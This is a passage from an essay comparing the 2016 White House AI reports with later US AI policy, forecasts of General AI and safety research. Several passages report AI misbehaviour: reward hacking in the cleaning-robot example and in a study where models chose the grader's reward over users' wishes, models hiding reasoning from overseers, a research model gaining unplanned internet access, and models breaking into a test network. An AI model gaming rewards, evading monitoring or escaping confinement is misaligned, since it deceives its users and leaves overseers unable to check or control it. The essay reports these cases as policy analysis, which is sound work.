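Staff were another link to 2016. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff when the order came out, had directed the National Economic Council in 2016, when it helped with the AI workshops and the economy report. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, by then led by Matheny, had helped shape the order, including its reporting requirements. If so, Matheny, one of the leaders of the 2016 R&D plan, influenced the part of Biden's policy that differed most from the 2016 reports.

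### Trump's second term

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan, GovCIO reported. Kratsios, now director of OSTP, wrote the plan with David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. CSET pointed out that the plan's main measures were only proposals and were limited to the tools available to the federal government. Obama's advisers had worked under much the same limits.

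The AI Action Plan shares some goals with the 2016 reports, including research that companies might neglect, better data sets, standards and retraining for workers. Obama's advisers had wanted agencies to ask which risks AI increased as well as which rules stood in its way. In the text archived by AGORA, the plan's section on regulation is almost entirely about removing obstacles. OSTP then asked the public in September 2025 which federal rules were hindering AI.

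Like the October 2016 report, the Action Plan proposes using federal funding to influence the states, but for nearly the opposite purpose. The report suggested using the terms of federal grants to make the AI systems that states buy fairer and more transparent. Under the Action Plan, agencies are to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related money, and to limit funding if those laws might make the funding less effective.

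Trump's officials planned a new edition of the R&D plan. They asked for comments on it in April 2025, and they promised in the Action Plan that OSTP would lead the work and that the new edition would prioritize research on how AI systems work inside and how to control them. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have appeared. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, wrote in August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably meaning this one. The ten most recent items on the White House's OSTP news page, dated May to October 2026, do not include it.

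The plan could also come out under another name. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", although Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still used the old term. The new edition is late, as it was due by May 2026, three years after the last one.

Despite the delay, the administration has been active on AI more generally. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) judged that by late August the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Another nine were in progress, and the remaining 33 could not be verified from public sources. In July the administration also announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. Yet Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion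 to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that same week that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Obama's advisers had argued that the country spent too little on research of every kind, an argument Trump's advisers have accepted mainly for AI.

### Which ideas depended on the 2016 reports

The economy report's larger proposals had the least success. Biden proposed free community college again in 2021, but Congress dropped it from his spending bill. Wage insurance and a training budget comparable to Germany's made no more progress. The Action Plan includes retraining and a new Labor Department centre to study AI's effects on jobs, but it relies on money that agencies already have, and an administration of either party can do little more without Congress.

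Some form of national research plan would almost certainly have come anyway. Canada and China both published AI strategies in 2017, and Trump's order followed large commitments by China and other countries (O'Brien, 2019, *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*). Competition with China would have pushed any president towards funding AI research and setting standards. The government would almost certainly have sought information about the most powerful models too. Even after revoking Biden's reporting rules, Trump's officials found that they needed some way to test these models, and they finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026. They had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

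Competition with China did not require the research plan to have seven strategies in that order, or the subcommittee to have that name. Without a plan from Obama's advisers, Trump's would probably have written one with similar priorities by 2019 or 2020, but they would have had to start from scratch and set up the coordinating bodies first. Obama's team saved them perhaps a year or two and chose much of the wording that federal research agencies used until at least 2023.

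## What the advisers foresaw and missed about advanced AI

The National Science and Technology Council gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, about half a page of the October report. It described the fear that an intelligent system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until people could no longer understand or control the results. At worst, humans would go extinct. The council then explained why this fear should not drive policy:

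1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Extending Narrow AI has not led to General AI.
3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are right.
4. Long-term concerns about superintelligence should therefore have little effect on current policy.

If the claim about policies is true, the conclusion follows no matter how soon General AI arrives, so the conclusion depends on the forecast only if that claim is false.

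### The 20-year forecast

In their letter at the front of the report, Holdren and Smith thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or before October 2036. The council gave a less specific forecast of at least decades, which it presented as the consensus of private-sector experts.

A survey that the council cited later in the report doesn't fit this forecast well. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI, and half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. If a typical respondent gave even odds for 2040, and thought that General AI had the same chance of arriving in each year from 2016 if it had not arrived already, the chance of its arriving by 2036 would be 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44 percent. Someone who expected most of the progress to come late would give a lower figure,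 but to get below 10 percent, they would have to assign more than 40 of the 50 percentage points to the four years after 2036.

The council had some reason to discount the survey, whose respondents included people who had attended a conference on General AI and probably expected it sooner than most researchers did. Professional societies were more sceptical in submissions to OSTP that MIRI excerpted. The Association for the Advancement of AI reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, and a group within the Association for Computing Machinery thought it was decades away, if it ever came. The field also had a history of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

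But the failure of past forecasts was a poor reason for the council to be confident in its own. It cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips, and its own forecast looked 20 years ahead. It also noted that recent progress had surprised the experts. On a popular image recognition test, the best system's error rate had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. On the evidence of 2016, it was reasonable to think that General AI would probably take more than 20 years, but not to call its arrival within that time "very unlikely".

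The advisers' 20-year forecast has another decade to run, and AI does not yet match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, but it is much closer than they expected. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model.

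The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecasters have expected fast progress for years and may be too early again. Even if they are several years too early, General AI would still arrive before 2036.

### Milestones on the way to General AI

The advisers were less accurate about how AI would develop than about when, though they left some room for other possibilities. In the R&D plan, the council's computing research group, NITRD, found "little progress" in general AI but described a possible new wave of research that might produce systems able to generalise across broader kinds of task.

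At the 2016 workshops and meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted their answers into three types of milestone.

| Milestone | What it would look like | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Not reached for housework, partly reached for work on a computer |
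| Unification of AI methods | One method for applications that used to need several | Largely reached |
| Transfer learning | A model trained to translate English into Spanish quickly learns Chinese to French, or Russian poetry | Reached |

Progress on transfer learning came a month after the October report. In November 2016, Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google described a system trained to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English. It could also translate directly between Japanese and Korean, although its training included no examples of that pair. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of a text, could attempt many new tasks when its instructions included a few examples. Its successors write, translate, program and interpret images.

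The council was right that nobody could build a general system by extending a chess program or an image classifier. It missed the possibility that predicting text, an apparently narrow task, would require so many different abilities that a model trained to do it would become useful for most other narrow tasks.

Monitoring was meant to protect the government if the forecast was wrong. The council asked the AI subcommittee to track milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials (recommendation 10). It also recommended that the government watch progress in other countries (recommendation 11) and that companies keep the government informed, including about milestones they expected to reach soon (recommendation 12).

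Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired* magazine that autumn, which MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show when general AI was approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

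Watching for milestones was a good idea, but the council did not say what officials should do when AI reached one, such as reviewing policy, funding new research or placing a duty on companies. Models had largely passed two of the three milestones by the early 2020s, yet the government did not require developers to report on their most powerful models until Biden's 2023 order.

### Whether the same policies would do

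There were good reasons for fears of superintelligence to make almost no difference to policy in 2016. No existing system came close to needing special rules. The most impressive, AlphaGo, played a board game, and researchers did not publish the design behind today's language models until 2017. A law against dangerous General AI would probably have covered the wrong technology, but better security, better testing and officials who understand AI help with both mild and extreme risks.

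The advisers also recommended research on the extreme risks, and MIRI welcomed the report partly for that reason. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) similarly advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but to recognise that safety measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence.

Even so, some policies make sense only if the fears have a fair chance of being right. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had called for democratic control of AI since 2002, proposed such a policy a month after the October report came out. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) wanted the government to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced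 system. AI no more powerful than translation software would not justify such a programme. Hibbard suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming people, but he offered no evidence of this.

Stopping development is a more drastic example. In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement calling for a halt, which The World covered in *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher who backed the call, said in a discussion published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, that there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. If he is wrong about the danger, a halt would give up large benefits for nothing.

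The most important choice in 2016 was about research funding. The council wanted more federal money for AI, partly to speed up progress. Faster progress is mostly good unless superintelligence is dangerous. In that case, it leaves less time to learn how to control superintelligence, and the government should put safety research first.

OSTP received specific proposals for such research. In a submission that MIRI quoted, Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four "shovel ready" topics, including how to keep an AI system from resisting people who try to interrupt it. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public funding could help researchers start early on systems that learn what their users value, "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur".

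The council's own evidence supported starting safety research early. Researchers had told it that major advances in computer science take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods take as long, and General AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040, serious work on them had to begin by 2025. So even someone who accepted that General AI was decades away had reason to pay for long-term safety research in 2016. The claim about policies was wrong for research funding, though roughly right for regulation at the time.

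### Safety problems the advisers identified

The technical discussion of safety in the October report has aged much better than the forecast. The National Science and Technology Council quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper from June 2016 whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. He now runs Anthropic. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

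- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although people can't check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it may try new ways to mop, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
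- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

Reward hacking and scalable oversight are now central problems for the companies that build AI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which leaves the people overseeing them less to check.

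The council summed up the robot's problems as a lack of common sense, but that was only part of the explanation. A system can understand its instructions and still pursue something else. The models in Højmark's experiment had learned what their users wanted, yet more training moved them towards what the grader rewarded.

The advisers also looked for ways to gain confidence in systems that nobody fully understands. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, recommended listing possible bad outcomes and testing for each. The council illustrated the need for this with photo-captioning software that had done well in general tests but labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Moore's method would have caught that error if somebody had thought of it beforehand, but it gives little protection against failures nobody imagines.

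A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The council pointed to the experience of engineers who build aircraft and power plants, and asked AI and safety professionals to develop a mature field of AI safety engineering (recommendation 19). OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The advisers saw early that AI would need safety cases, but did not suggest that a regulator should require or check them.

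They also foresaw a problem for their monitoring plan. In 2016 commercial laboratories published much of their research, and the council warned that competition might make them more secretive. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, had cited OpenAI, then a non-profit, as evidence that private organisations were ahead in addressing the risks. OpenAI now competes commercially with Anthropic. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell. The public therefore cannot judge how close General AI is by looking at the products available to them.

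### Research on self-improving systems

The R&D plan of 2016 contains a short passage on long-term safety that takes self-improving AI seriously as a research problem. In it, NITRD noted that software might eventually make substantial changes to itself, and called for research on four safeguards:

- systems that monitor their own behaviour for consistency with their designers' original goals
- confinement, which prevents a system's release while people are evaluating it
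- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- values that a system provably cannot lose when it modifies itself

Trump's officials kept this passage word for word in *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). They added a call for ways to contain AI that keep pace with its capabilities and admitted that technical solutions to known safety and security problems "remain elusive".

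Biden's officials replaced the passage in 2023. In the new text, the National Science and Technology Council named "existential risk" from General AI, which the 2016 plan had not done. The council also warned of specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the intended task. But it removed the four safeguards, which had given researchers more specific guidance, and wrote only that such risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

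The task force behind the R&D plan correctly identified confinement as a problem, and ten years later it is a present concern. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

### AI in cyber defence

The National Science and Technology Council expected AI to automate some of the time-consuming expert work of protecting computer systems, so that many more organisations could afford strong defences. It cited the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In the final on 4 August 2016, software had to find and repair security flaws without human help. The council recognised that attackers would use AI too, and wanted agencies to prepare for how AI and computer security would affect each other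 (recommendation 22).

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years.

Attacks have also become cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, December 2026). Both broke in unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real network would probably be harder to attack. Both are general-purpose models that also write essays and translate. The council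 had discussed cyber security as an application of Narrow AI, so it had no reason to expect that better general models would also be better at hacking.

### The advisers' later views

It is hard to tell whether Holdren, Smith, Kalil and Lyons have changed their minds about General AI. A week after the October report, Lyons told Federal News Network that signs of AI's progress would include better public services and lower costs to taxpayers. She was talking about government's use of AI, so her answer does not show what she thought about superintelligence.

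Felten has explained his views in detail, though mostly before the rise of large language models. In *AI 101*, a set of slides from after his return to Princeton, he borrowed the line that Narrow AI is useful for making money and General AI for making movies. He still saw "not much progress" towards General AI. He also expected AI to overtake people at different times on different tasks and to make errors unlike human ones. Both predictions have held up well.

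In January 2018 he wrote a series of posts for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He called himself a "Singularity skeptic" and challenged the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

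Felten replied in his second post for Princeton CITP that designing better machines might have diminishing returns. He gave the example of chess, where computing power grew exponentially for more than 30 years but the Elo rating of the best programs, a standard measure of skill, rose in roughly a straight line. If machine design works the same way, so that intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to log *I*, then after a time *T* it will have grown roughly like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. If the rate were proportional to *I* itself, growth would be exponential.

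In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten acknowledged readers' objection that a straight line in Elo ratings might hide exponential improvement. The Elo formula partly supports this objection. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess supports Felten's skepticism depends on whether ratings or odds better reflect the ability to design machines, which nobody knows.

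Paul Christiano, a co-author of the "Concrete Problems" paper, raised another objection in the comments on Felten's first post. Felten had written that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. Christiano replied that human output had done so over the long run, with population growth rising from 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad is closer to Felten. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

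Good had claimed that an intelligence explosion was certain, and Felten showed that it is not. But a government deciding whether to prepare needs to know whether an explosion is plausible, and Felten's argument doesn't settle that. It is also of little use in predicting when General AI will arrive, because machines could reach human-level intelligence gradually, without an explosion.

AI has started to do some of the work of improving AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. But Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Automated research can grow quickly without making the whole field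 move much faster if other steps, such as running large experiments, still take as long. Felten had this kind of diminishing return in mind, but a few months of data from two companies cannot show how long it will last.
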